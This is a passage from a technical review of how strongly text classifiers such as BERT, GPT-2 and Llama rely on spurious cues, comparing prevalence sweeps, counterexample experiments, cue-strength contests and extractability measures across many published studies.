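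For a fairer comparison, Kasa and colleagues built a toy numerical task. Each example has a core feature that depends on the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a few noise features. They trained a small discriminative network (17,410 parameters) and a small generative one (18,440) with the same data, optimizer and stopping rule. The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary along the core feature. The generative network learned a distorted boundary that favoured the majority pattern, and it did worse on the minority examples at every data size. A pair of small transformers ranked the same way.

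The toy experiment keeps reliability at 90% throughout, so it can compare types of classifier but cannot show how the gap changes with reliability. It also mixes two kinds of failure: relying on the spurious feature and modeling the inputs poorly. The generative network's accuracy fell to near random with more columns of noise. A classifier that relied only on the spurious feature would still score about 90% on data like the training data, so near-random accuracy on such data would point to a poor model of the inputs.

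Kasa and colleagues' explanation is that a generative classifier has to model everything in the text, including its style, and gives a low probability to texts that break the usual pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, because perfect generative and discriminative classifiers make identical decisions by Bayes' rule, and a text that is unlikely under both labels need not be misclassified.

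GPT-2 may go wrong by counting the style as evidence many times. It multiplies the probabilities of all the words, and style affects nearly every word. If each of 25 words favoured the style's usual label by only 1.2 to 1, the product would be about 95 to 1, whereas the style as a whole justifies odds of 9 to 1 at a 90/10 split. An ideal model would recognize the style from the opening words and stop counting it as new evidence, but an imperfect one might keep counting it.

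*A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) found the opposite on MNLI, after inserting a label token before the hypothesis much as He and colleagues did. As the rate rose, the discriminative model quickly became biased, while the generative one stayed unbiased. The two findings are compatible if the generative models score different parts of the text. A model that scores only the premise, given the hypothesis and a candidate label, does not score a token in the hypothesis, so predicting that token does not raise any label's score. In Kasa's design, the model must score the style as part of the text.

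### Toxic comments without an inserted cue

Kasa and colleagues also tested CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with annotations for eight identities such as "female" or "Muslim". Mentions of some identities correlate with the toxic label, so they may act as cues. They did not vary the strength of this correlation, so the result is a single point rather than a sweep. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three columns are models trained from scratch, and the "label last" and "masked label" rows are hybrids that train on whole sequences but predict the label in a single step.

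| Classifier | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Generative GPT-2 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Masked label | 0.0 | 48.3 | 44.2 | 50.0 |

Overall accuracy ranges only from 88 to 93%, so here too large differences don't show up in the average. The hybrids usually do better than the fully generative model, which fits the idea that adding up evidence over every word hurts performance.

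The two zeros are weak evidence that the models rely on the identity cue, because both models may be labeling every comment "not toxic." Each has an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.833, as such a classifier would if 88.6% of the comments are not toxic. It would fail on toxic comments whether or not they mention an identity. The other rows have the same problem to a lesser degree, because toxic comments are rare and any classifier will tend to miss them. Accuracy on toxic comments that mention no identity would show how much of the failure comes from the identity cue.

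### Words, styles and topics at three strengths

Zhou and colleagues compared more kinds of cue than anyone else in this literature. Besides the word "honestly", they used a set of 15 synonymous phrases, a sentence naming a country or city, formal or casual wording, and the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway. They trained models at strengths λ of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and tested them on texts with the pattern reversed. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the four-emotion task, averaged over five runs.

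| Cue and test | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", reversed | 81.0 | 49.3 | 20.3 |
| "Honestly", original texts | 88.5 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Synonyms, reversed | 84.5 | 79.1 | 50.2 |
| Country or city, reversed | 83.4 | 76.7 | 33.7 |
| Formal or casual, reversed | 70.0 | 61.2 | 30.2 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway, reversed | 50.9 | 36.8 | 18.7 |

The two rows for "honestly" describe the same classifiers. As the cue gets stronger, their accuracy hardly changes on the original texts, which lack the planted word, but falls by 61 points on the reversed texts. Testing only on ordinary text would therefore not reveal the harm.

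For most of the cues, the step from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers accuracy much more than the step from 0.6 to 0.8. The exception is "Honestly", where the losses are 29 and 32 points. Accuracy for the author styles starts low, partly because rewriting the texts makes the task harder. Even with the pattern intact, BERT scored only 70 to 74% on the rewritten texts.

At λ = 0.8, a fifth of the training texts that express excitement lack "honestly". The last step, to λ = 1.0, leaves none without it, but in the reversed test every text that expresses excitement lacks the word.

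Neutral texts never contain "honestly" in training, at any λ, but always contain it in the reversed test. A classifier that strictly followed the training statistics would therefore misclassify every neutral text in that test, even at λ = 0.6. BERT's average F1 score over the four emotions was only 6 points lower on the reversed texts than on the original ones, too small a drop for it to have misclassified the whole neutral class. At moderate strength, then, BERT relied on the cue less than the training data would justify.

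The reversed pattern reduced accuracy less on restaurant reviews, which had 9,500 training texts compared with 1,619 for the emotion task. BERT's accuracy fell from 58.6% at a strength of 0.6 to 54.2% at 0.8 and 36.4% at 1.0. Zhou and colleagues also used SHAP, an attribution method, to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction in 100 reviews. The average contribution of "honestly" towards a five-star prediction nearly tripled, from 0.53 at 0.8 to 1.58 at 1.0, the same interval in which accuracy fell most sharply.

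Only one of their cues has a strength that corresponds directly to reliability. The model predicts the rating of a beer's palate (its feel in the mouth) from a palate review paired with an aroma review, and λ is the probability that the two ratings match in training. On test reviews where the ratings conflict, BERT scored 87.9% at λ = 0.6, 84.6% at 0.8 and 69.5% at 1.0. At λ = 0.8, about 400 of the 2,000 training reviews were counterexamples, enough to keep accuracy within 3.3 points of its level at 0.6.

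Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On the emotion task, reversing the "honestly" pattern at full strength left them with 38 to 55% accuracy, compared with 20% for BERT, and the country-or-city sentence barely affected them. In the restaurant-review test of "honestly", the 13-billion-parameter model scored 72.7% with the pattern intact, but only 17.6% on the original reviews and 16.9% with the pattern reversed. These scores apparently come from a single run, since the results table has a spreadsheet division-by-zero error in place of the variance, so they are weak evidence that larger models are more vulnerable.

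### Ten and ninety percent in models that write answers

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, studied generative models rather than classifiers. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a word limit. In each training set, either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from preferences between good and bad answers.

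More spurious data did not always hurt. The figures below are averages over the three model sizes.

| Pattern in the training answers | Method | At 10% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: always "no answer" | Supervised | 46.5 | 10.8 |
| Document questions: always "no answer" | DPO | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Document questions: includes a date | Supervised | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Arithmetic: result between 1 and 5 | Supervised | 53.8 | 64.3 |
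| Arithmetic: result between 1 and 5 | KTO | 80.0 | 75.1 |

What each pattern teaches helps explain the contrast. A model that learns to mention a date can still answer the question correctly, so the habit is harmless under this scoring. Teaching a model to reply "no answer" amounts to training it on the wrong task, because it then gets the question wrong whenever an answer exists.

Here the pattern is in the answer that the model must produce, not in the input as a hint about the label, so reliability in the classifier sense does not apply. The experiment also tested only two levels, which can't show where a decline begins. Still, it makes it doubtful that a 90% share of spurious data is dangerous regardless of the pattern and the task.

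### The sweeps on common terms

The table converts each classifier sweep to reliability and the number of exceptions (counterexamples or unmarked texts) in the training data. For Singh, it assumes the likely training size of 2,000.

| Sweep | Where the fall shows | Reliability there | Exceptions there | Cue in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, label name, SNLI | Above *p* = 0.6 | 73% | About 147,000 counterexamples | Random |
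| Sanh and colleagues, digit, MNLI, BERT-base | About *p* = 0.6 | 60% | 8,000 counterexamples | Apparently always wrong |
| Kasa and colleagues, style, SST-2, BERT | No starting point given; 27% at 90/10 | 90% at 90/10 | 100 counterexamples per 1,000 at 90/10 | Random, worst group reported |
| Zhou and colleagues, aroma rating, BERT | Mostly between λ = 0.8 and 1.0 | 80 to 100% | 400 counterexamples, then none | Always wrong |
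| Zhou and colleagues, "honestly", emotions, BERT | Between λ = 0.6 and 0.8 | Differs by emotion | Differs by emotion | Reversed |
| Singh, capitals, SST-2 | Visible at 90%, steep after 95% | 100% | 100 unmarked texts at 95%, 20 at 99% | Absent, though plain lower case may act as the cue |

BERT appears in all four studies that use counterexamples or reversed patterns, and in each its accuracy falls as the cue gets stronger. Where the published numbers allow steps to be compared, the last step usually brings the largest drop. The models in He et al. lose more accuracy between 0.9 and 1 than between 0.6 and 0.9, and for most of Zhou's cues, most of the loss comes after 0.8. Singh's sweep shows the same pattern, although accuracy in the older sweeps begins to fall at a much lower cue reliability.

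Much of the disagreement about how heavily classifiers rely on the cue disappears when the tests match. A classifier that follows the cue completely scores 0% if the cue is always wrong, 33% if it is random among three labels, and 50% if it is random between two. If the cue is missing, heavy reliance may not show, as with BERT's 88.8% on texts without "honestly". The 27% for BERT on rewritten film reviews and the 71% on image captions therefore measure different things. On pairs with a wrong label name, He and colleagues' BERT would have scored about 56%, still higher than 27% but closer to it.

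When the exceptions are counterexamples, their share of the training set seems to matter more than their number for when accuracy starts to fall. At a cheating rate of 0.6, He and colleagues had about 18 times as many counterexamples as Sanh and colleagues, yet BERT's accuracy started to drop at about that rate in both studies. If the number mattered more, the drop should have started at a much higher cheating rate in the larger set. The comparison is loose, because the tasks, cues and tests all differ and both starting points are approximate readings of a curve.

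## Experiments that add or remove counterexamples

The sweeps above have few measurements at reliabilities between 90% and 100%, where accuracy tends to fall fastest. Other experiments cover that range more closely by starting with a training set in which the cue is nearly always right, then adding or removing counterexamples, sometimes as few as two. Most of these experiments date from 2020 and 2021, so their exact thresholds may not hold for newer models.

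### The rare counterexamples in MNLI and QQP

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked why pretrained models such as BERT do better than older networks on HANS, which tests whether classifiers rely on word overlap. Every hypothesis in HANS reuses words from its premise, but only half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments, so a classifier that predicts entailment from word overlap alone scores about 50%.

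They made the same comparison on QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs from Quora. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, has 677 pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
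| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raises accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points but has no consistent effect on PAWS. Tu and colleagues attribute both results to counterexamples in the training data, which they call minority examples. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs (0.18%), the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. QQP has 247 pairs (0.07%) that use the same words but are not paraphrases.

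To test this explanation, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and with 6.4% gone, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference. If the 6.4% is a share of the whole training set, it is about 25,000 pairs, 35 times the number with complete overlap. The models therefore seem to have learned from many pairs that only partly contradict the shortcut, because most but not all of their words match. This makes it hard to count the counterexamples in a natural dataset.

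The removal on QQP was much smaller. Tu and colleagues first trained BERT-base on QQP together with other sets of sentence pairs, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Deleting 228 of the counterexamples from QQP, 0.06% of the training data, lowered PAWS accuracy to 38.2%, whereas deleting 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP itself was 91.3% in all three cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

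### Why the gap depends on training length

BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI and QQP after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues also tracked non-entailment MNLI pairs with an overlap of at least 80%. Training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs.

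Classifiers learn counterexamples slowly, partly because counterexamples are rare. With 32 examples per update, only about one update in 17 includes any of MNLI's 727 full-overlap counterexamples. Early in training, ordinary examples determine most of the change in the weights. Once the classifier fits them, they contribute little to the loss, and counterexamples account for a growing share of the remaining loss. Further training can then reduce reliance on the cue even after accuracy on ordinary examples stops changing.

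The size of a measured gap therefore depends on when training stops. In an earlier study with shorter fine-tuning, BERT-base scored 84.0% on MNLI and 53.8% on HANS, a difference of 30 points, compared with 22 points after the longer training. MNLI and HANS differ in more than the cue, so neither figure is strictly a robustness gap. In *UNMASK*, a study of how to find shortcuts, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT-base on MNLI for at most five epochs with much larger batches, and it scored about 52% on HANS. Their RoBERTa-base reached 74.5% within the same limit, about the same as in Tu's longer runs, so training length may matter less for models with more pretraining.

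This affects the shape of a sweep's curve as well as its height. Singh trained for three epochs at every ratio. If a classifier needs more passes to learn from 20 exceptions than from 200, a fixed number of epochs leaves it further from its final accuracy at 99% than at 90%, and the curve looks steeper than it would after full training. Choosing the best epoch by ordinary accuracy doesn't fix this, because that accuracy levels off first.

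### Ten, thirty or a hundred counterexamples

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built training sets that fit two rules equally well. One rule uses a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other uses a surface feature, such as whether the sentence is in title case (with a capital on each word). Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features gives 20 tasks. In the purely ambiguous version, every training example agrees with both rules.

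They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data (10, 30 or 100 of 10,000 sentences) with counterexamples, whose labels follow the linguistic rule and contradict the surface one. The two rules conflict on every test sentence, and the test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences. Warstadt and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 if the classifier always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither.

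The models were versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, plus the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested whether each model could learn each feature when no other feature was available, and excluded results where it couldn't.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
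|---|---|
| 1 million | Transition incomplete even at 100 |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Transition already under way with none |

Warstadt and colleagues call each of these changes a phase transition. The change is abrupt as a share of the training data, since the model pretrained on 1 billion words switches as the fraction of examples that fit the surface rule falls from 99.9% to 99.7%. But each step roughly triples the number of counterexamples, so the experiment only shows that the switch happens somewhere within that tripling. The results also pool 20 tasks, several pretrained models and three learning rates, so they don't show whether individual runs switch suddenly.

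The title-case tasks most resemble Singh's capitalization sweep. Warstadt and colleagues found that their models relied much more on title case than on the linguistic features. When the competing feature was an irregular past-tense verb, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to follow the linguistic rule reliably, while RoBERTa-base needed 10.

Singh's larger comparison also had 10,000 training texts with 100 exceptions, and there Llama still misclassified about 30% of clean sentences. One likely reason for the difference is that an irregular verb determines the label in every one of Warstadt's sentences, while the wording of a film review leaves some doubt about its sentiment. A classifier of reviews therefore loses information if it ignores a nearly perfect cue. The exceptions also differ, because Singh's were unmarked texts, and at most the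 negative half of them could have acted as counterexamples. The results for title case are therefore probably too optimistic for ordinary classification.

### From two counterexamples to a thousand

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In one of their tasks, the grammatical sentences contain a negation word, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The counterexamples also contain a negation word but are ungrammatical, as in "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". They tested 20 combinations of grammatical rule and cue, each with 2,000 training sentences.

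Without counterexamples, half of the sentences have the cue and are grammatical, and the other half lack the cue and are ungrammatical. If counterexamples replace equal numbers of sentences in each half, we can calculate the cue's reliability from the counterexample rate.

| Share of counterexamples | Number in 2,000 | Reliability of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 98.0% |
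| 5% | 100 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 200 | 81.8% |
| 20% | 400 | 66.7% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 33.3% |

For each combination, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the classifier's F-score exceeded 0.99. This rate varied widely. For some combinations, the models ignored the cue even when it was right in every training sentence. For others, T5 kept misclassifying sentences with a misleading cue until counterexamples made up a substantial share of the data. The rate tended to be higher when the grammatical rule was harder to extract from the model's representations than the cue was.

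With thresholds this far apart, averaging over all 20 combinations would also hide any sudden switch in a single one. Every counterexample in this design is ungrammatical, so at a rate of 50%, three quarters of the training sentences are labeled ungrammatical. A classifier could therefore improve on the counterexamples just by answering "ungrammatical" more often. Lovering and colleagues report that error on grammatical sentences with the cue generally stayed low, so this label imbalance is unlikely to explain much of the recovery.

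They also trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, where the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the true rule was "contains a 1", the network made no errors with counterexamples in 0.1% of the sequences (200). When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, the network failed to learn that the rule alone decides the label, even with a large share of counterexamples.

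In these experiments, all the counterexamples have the cue without the positive label. The reverse kind, a positive example without the cue, is often harder to obtain. For instance, a person usually has to write an entailment pair whose sentences share few words. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) had earlier varied both kinds with a similar network in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, adding up to 100,000 of each to 200,000 training sequences.

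Adding a small number of counterexamples sometimes lowered accuracy on some sequences. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 positive sequences without the cue, accuracy rose on sequences of that kind but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither the cue nor the true feature. The network had apparently switched from labeling sequences without a 2 (the cue) as negative to labeling them as positive, so it still relied on the cue. Overall accuracy can therefore look flat while a classifier swaps one shortcut for another. Accuracy rose on every kind of sequence only after they added more than about 2,000. The two kinds of counterexample also could not replace each other. With the hardest rule and at most 10 positive examples without the cue, adding negative examples with the cue did not improve accuracy on cue-free positives, no matter how many were added.

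### Screening real datasets for cues

No one sets the prevalence of cues in a dataset such as MNLI or has a full list of them. In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. The method then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns associated with a label. The researchers selected ten such patterns from MNLI.

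A classifier may ignore such a pattern, so UNMASK next examines the counterexamples. For a cue associated with contradiction, such as a negation word in the hypothesis, these are the training pairs that contain the cue but have a different label. UNMASK compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts contradiction on these pairs with how often it predicts contradiction on pairs without the cue. A significantly higher rate on the counterexamples suggests that the cue makes the classifier more likely to predict contradiction.

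All ten cues passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. But pairs with a cue may differ from pairs without it in other ways. UNMASK therefore also has a language model edit the cue out of each text without changing the correct label, then measures how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue drops. This second test confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

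The table shows six of them. The shares are calculated from the published coverage and precision, assuming that the three labels are equally common, as they are in UNMASK's sample.

| Cue and associated label | Prevalence | Counterexamples | Reliability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words, entailment | 29.5% | 46% | 39% | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis, contradiction | 10.5% | 9.3% | 53% | Both |
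| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one sentence only, contradiction | 2.1% | 0.8% | 73% | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis, contradiction | 1.4% | 0.5% | 72% | BERT |
| "All", "never" and similar words with opposite meanings, contradiction | 0.5% | 0.1% | 80% | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis, contradiction | 0.3% | 0.1% | 83% | Neither |

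Neither model detectably uses the most reliable cue, while the least reliable cue has the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by 15 points on average. Among these cues, prevalence is a better predictor of use than reliability is. A classifier can still use a cue that has thousands of counterexamples, as happens with negation words. Using these words can be rational, since a hypothesis that contains one has a 53% chance of being a contradiction, compared with 33% for hypotheses overall.

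This pattern may be less clear than it seems, partly because rare cues leave few texts to edit. The last cue was tested on only 27 pairs, so its average effect on BERT, a drop of 7.4 points, was not significant even though it was close to the 7.9 for negation. Its 83% reliability also seems to rest on about six examples in the validation sample. In addition, a human check of 50 edited MNLI pairs found five in which the correct label had arguably shifted, and in such cases a lower probability may be the right response.

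The screen alone is not enough to detect a shortcut. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, eight patterns such as "superb" or "stupid" passed it, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that BERT does not use these words as shortcuts. The small change may instead occur because a review of over 200 words has plenty of other evidence for the same sentiment, so losing one word hardly matters. A negative review containing "superb" is also likely to be mixed, and a classifier may misread it for reasons largely unrelated to that word.

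### Fraction or number

Most of these experiments can't distinguish the effect of the number of counterexamples from that of their fraction, because both change together. Warstadt and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 examples, and Lovering and colleagues used sets of 2,000 or 200,000. Jha and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their turning point is a count of 2,000 or a proportion of 1%. Comparing experiments at the same fraction doesn't help much. In Lovering and colleagues' study, 0.1% is two sentences in one experiment and 200 sequences in the other, but the models and tasks differ too.

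The best evidence that the number of counterexamples matters comes from a side experiment in which Tu and colleagues trained models on 11,990 examples from HANS or from PAWS, with no larger dataset mixed in. All models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they learned PAWS slowly and reached only about 90% with the full set. QQP's 247 counterexamples would therefore probably be too few to learn the PAWS pattern from, even if they were the entire training set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also reports that the feature a learner prefers depends on the amount of training data, which a rule based only on the fraction of counterexamples could not explain.

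The fraction of counterexamples still seems to matter, at least for a while. When it is low, counterexamples have little influence on each update, which fits their slow learning in MNLI. The number of counterexamples may therefore limit how much a classifier can eventually learn from them, while the fraction determines how long that takes. This would explain why He's and Sanh's BERT classifiers began to lose accuracy at a similar cheating rate despite very different numbers of counterexamples. This is still a conjecture, and Singh's experiments with two training sizes don't resolve it because the results differed between Llama and Gemma.

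Researchers could test directly whether accuracy depends on the number of counterexamples or on their fraction of the training set. They would put the same 100 counterexamples into training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and compare the results with a second series in which counterexamples always make up 1%. None of the classifier studies above does this, although the grid in *Chunky Post-Training* comes close for a stock phrase in generated answers. If the number matters, accuracy on a conflicting test set should stay level in the first series and rise in the second. If the fraction matters, accuracy should fall in the first and stay level in the second. Each training set would need a control of the same size without the cue, because classifiers also learn the task better from larger sets. The researchers would have to measure accuracy both after a fixed number of updates and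 after the classifier has fitted the counterexamples, since the two measurements could support different conclusions.

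## Why some cues and models fail earlier than others

Lovering and colleagues found that some cues took a much larger share of counterexamples to overcome than others, although the training statistics were the same for every cue. The difference must come from the cue, the feature that determines the label, or the model. Several experiments change one of these while holding the correlation between cue and label fixed.

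### Contests between perfectly correlated features

A 2026 experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, covered 37 features that a passage either has or lacks, including Spanish rather than English text, computer code, hedging, capital letters, a planted word, sycophancy and lying. The researchers trained classifiers on two features at a time. In one pair, every training passage in the first class was Spanish code and every passage in the second was English prose, so language and code predicted the class equally well. They then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that put Spanish prose in the first class had learned to detect Spanish, and one that put it in the second had learned to detect code.

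The researchers could build 663 pairs and trained on each in both directions (for example, also on English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features.

Each result is given in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes, measured in nats. Zero nats means even odds, 1 nat means odds of 2.7 to 1, and 5 nats means about 148 to 1. The margin of a contest is the log-odds in favour of one feature, averaged across the two kinds of test passage.

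A simple rule predicts most of these margins. Each feature has a single number, its strength, and the expected margin is the difference between two strengths:

margin of A over B = strength of A − strength of B

Chess ratings work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language has a strength of 13, hedging 8 and lying 2. Language should then beat hedging by 5 nats and lying by 11, and hedging should beat lying by 6 (about 400 to 1). Adding the same amount to all three strengths would not change these margins.

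To test the rule, the researchers estimated the strengths from all pairs but one and predicted the remaining pair. For fine-tuned classifiers, the rule was better at predicting the winning feature than the size of the margin. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs, and the predictions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in margins (R² = 0.74).

### Which features win

The strongest features include language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of some letters), which both appear throughout the passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest. In one test passage, every sentence was false, including a claim that engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, but the classifier still classified it by its flat tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats.

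Capital letters, leetspeak, planted strings and fixed opening sentences are all cues that a program applies to the text. For a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the strength of capitals as a cue closely matches how much they change those activations. Fine-tuning gives many of these programmed cues more weight than the change in activations would predict. A planted word appears only once in a passage, but a fine-tuned network can learn to detect it.

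The ranking is fairly stable across models. On a sample of 100 pairs, its rank correlation with the rankings from fine-tuned versions of four other models was between 0.82 and 0.92. Making a losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a dramatic lie, moved the margin by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58% of the near-ties but none of the clearly decided pairs, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats.

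Some results don't fit the idea that each feature has a single, fixed strength. When the researchers trained the classifier to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned to separate them by mood. When the classes were confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones, it learned to use confidence instead. If the strengths were fixed, the classifier would have favoured the same feature both times.

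Training was also unstable when features were nearly tied. In about 40% of those runs, the classifier gave almost every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on. If a cue in a prevalence sweep is about as strong as the task, individual runs could differ in the same way, and averaging them would obscure the differences.

### Naming the intended feature in the prompt

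An instruction can specify which of the two features matters when the labels in these training sets don't. The researchers added a prompt that named one feature and told the model to ignore everything else, and compared it with a neutral prompt of similar form. Naming a feature made the fine-tuned classifier rely on it more in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the classifier had favored the other feature. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, probably because its reliance on them had little room to increase.

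In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the instruction worked even for lying. The instruction had almost no effect on linear classifiers trained on the activations averaged over the passage, so it seems to change how the network uses its representation of the text more than the representation itself. These results all involve perfectly correlated features, so it is unclear how much an instruction would narrow the gap at a prevalence of 90 or 99%.

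An automated system carried out much of the work from human designs, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they give the overall story around an 80% chance of being right. Their main concern is how they generated the passages. Running more than a thousand contests reduces the risk of chance results, but not the risk of a flaw that all the passages share.

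### From perfect correlation to lower prevalence

At 100% correlation, no training example shows which feature is the right one. Strength therefore measures a default preference, which corresponds only to the 100% point on a prevalence curve. Two cues that both win at 100% could behave very differently at 95%. Ten exceptions might overcome the preference for one, while a thousand might not overcome the preference for the other. Each feature in a contest also determines the class completely, as in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, whereas the wording of a film review does not always do so.

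The researchers also relaxed the perfect correlation in two ways. First, they added counterexamples and found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their fraction of the training set. This is direct evidence on a question the older experiments left open, although all the doubts just described apply to it.

Second, they added a third kind of passage, which in the language example could be English code labelled as code, with Spanish prose held back for the test. This moved nearly every pair toward the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats, and classifiers handled the held-back kind of passage correctly in 69% of cases. The classifiers failed systematically when the cue was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, and the extra passages had almost no effect against leetspeak. Cue strength therefore has some predictive value even when the correlation is imperfect,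 since classifiers kept relying on the strongest cues despite extra passages that were enough to overcome weaker ones.

However, the test is hard. If the three kinds of passage are equally common, language predicts the right class in only two thirds of the training set, but every Spanish passage is still code. The training set therefore contains no example that would correct a classifier that labels Spanish prose as code. Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty with their two kinds of counterexample.

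### Extractability

Researchers measure a cue's strength in classifiers they have already trained. Lovering and colleagues wanted to predict, before fine-tuning, how much a classifier would rely on a cue. They based the prediction on the evidence against the cue in the training data and the extractability of each feature. Extractability is how easily a small classifier, called a probe, can recover a feature from the pretrained model's representations.

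Probe accuracy is a poor measure of extractability. Voita and Titov (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that probes can be about as accurate on random labels as on real linguistic ones. Voita and Titov instead measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations.

One way to measure how easy a feature is to extract is to train a probe on a growing set of examples and count the bits needed to encode each new label given the probe's prediction. A label takes 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, and about 0.014 bits if the probe gave it 99%. If a probe gives the correct label 50% on the first 100 of 1,000 examples and 99% on the rest, the labels take about 113 bits in total. If another probe stays at 50% for the first 800, they take about 803. Both probes end up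 equally accurate, but the feature that took 113 bits is much easier to extract.

Relative extractability is the description length of the cue divided by that of the intended feature, so a ratio below 1 means that the cue is easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ratio also predicts reliance on a cue when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. They had GPT-2 continue the opening words of film reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the result. GPT-2 received a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and for negative text if it did not.

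The table shows how many counterexamples (prompts with the cue but not the intended feature) the training data needed before GPT-2 earned a high reward on new counterexamples.

| Intended feature | Cue | Bits, cue | Bits, intended | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
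| "Film", not "movie" | "A" at start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$" in second place | "#" | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
| "$" in first place | "#" | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Hyphen at start | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

With 24,576 training prompts, 1% is about 246 counterexamples and 5% is about 1,229. Although the two cues had similar description lengths, they stopped misleading the model at quite different points, and the model needed more evidence to learn the harder intended feature.

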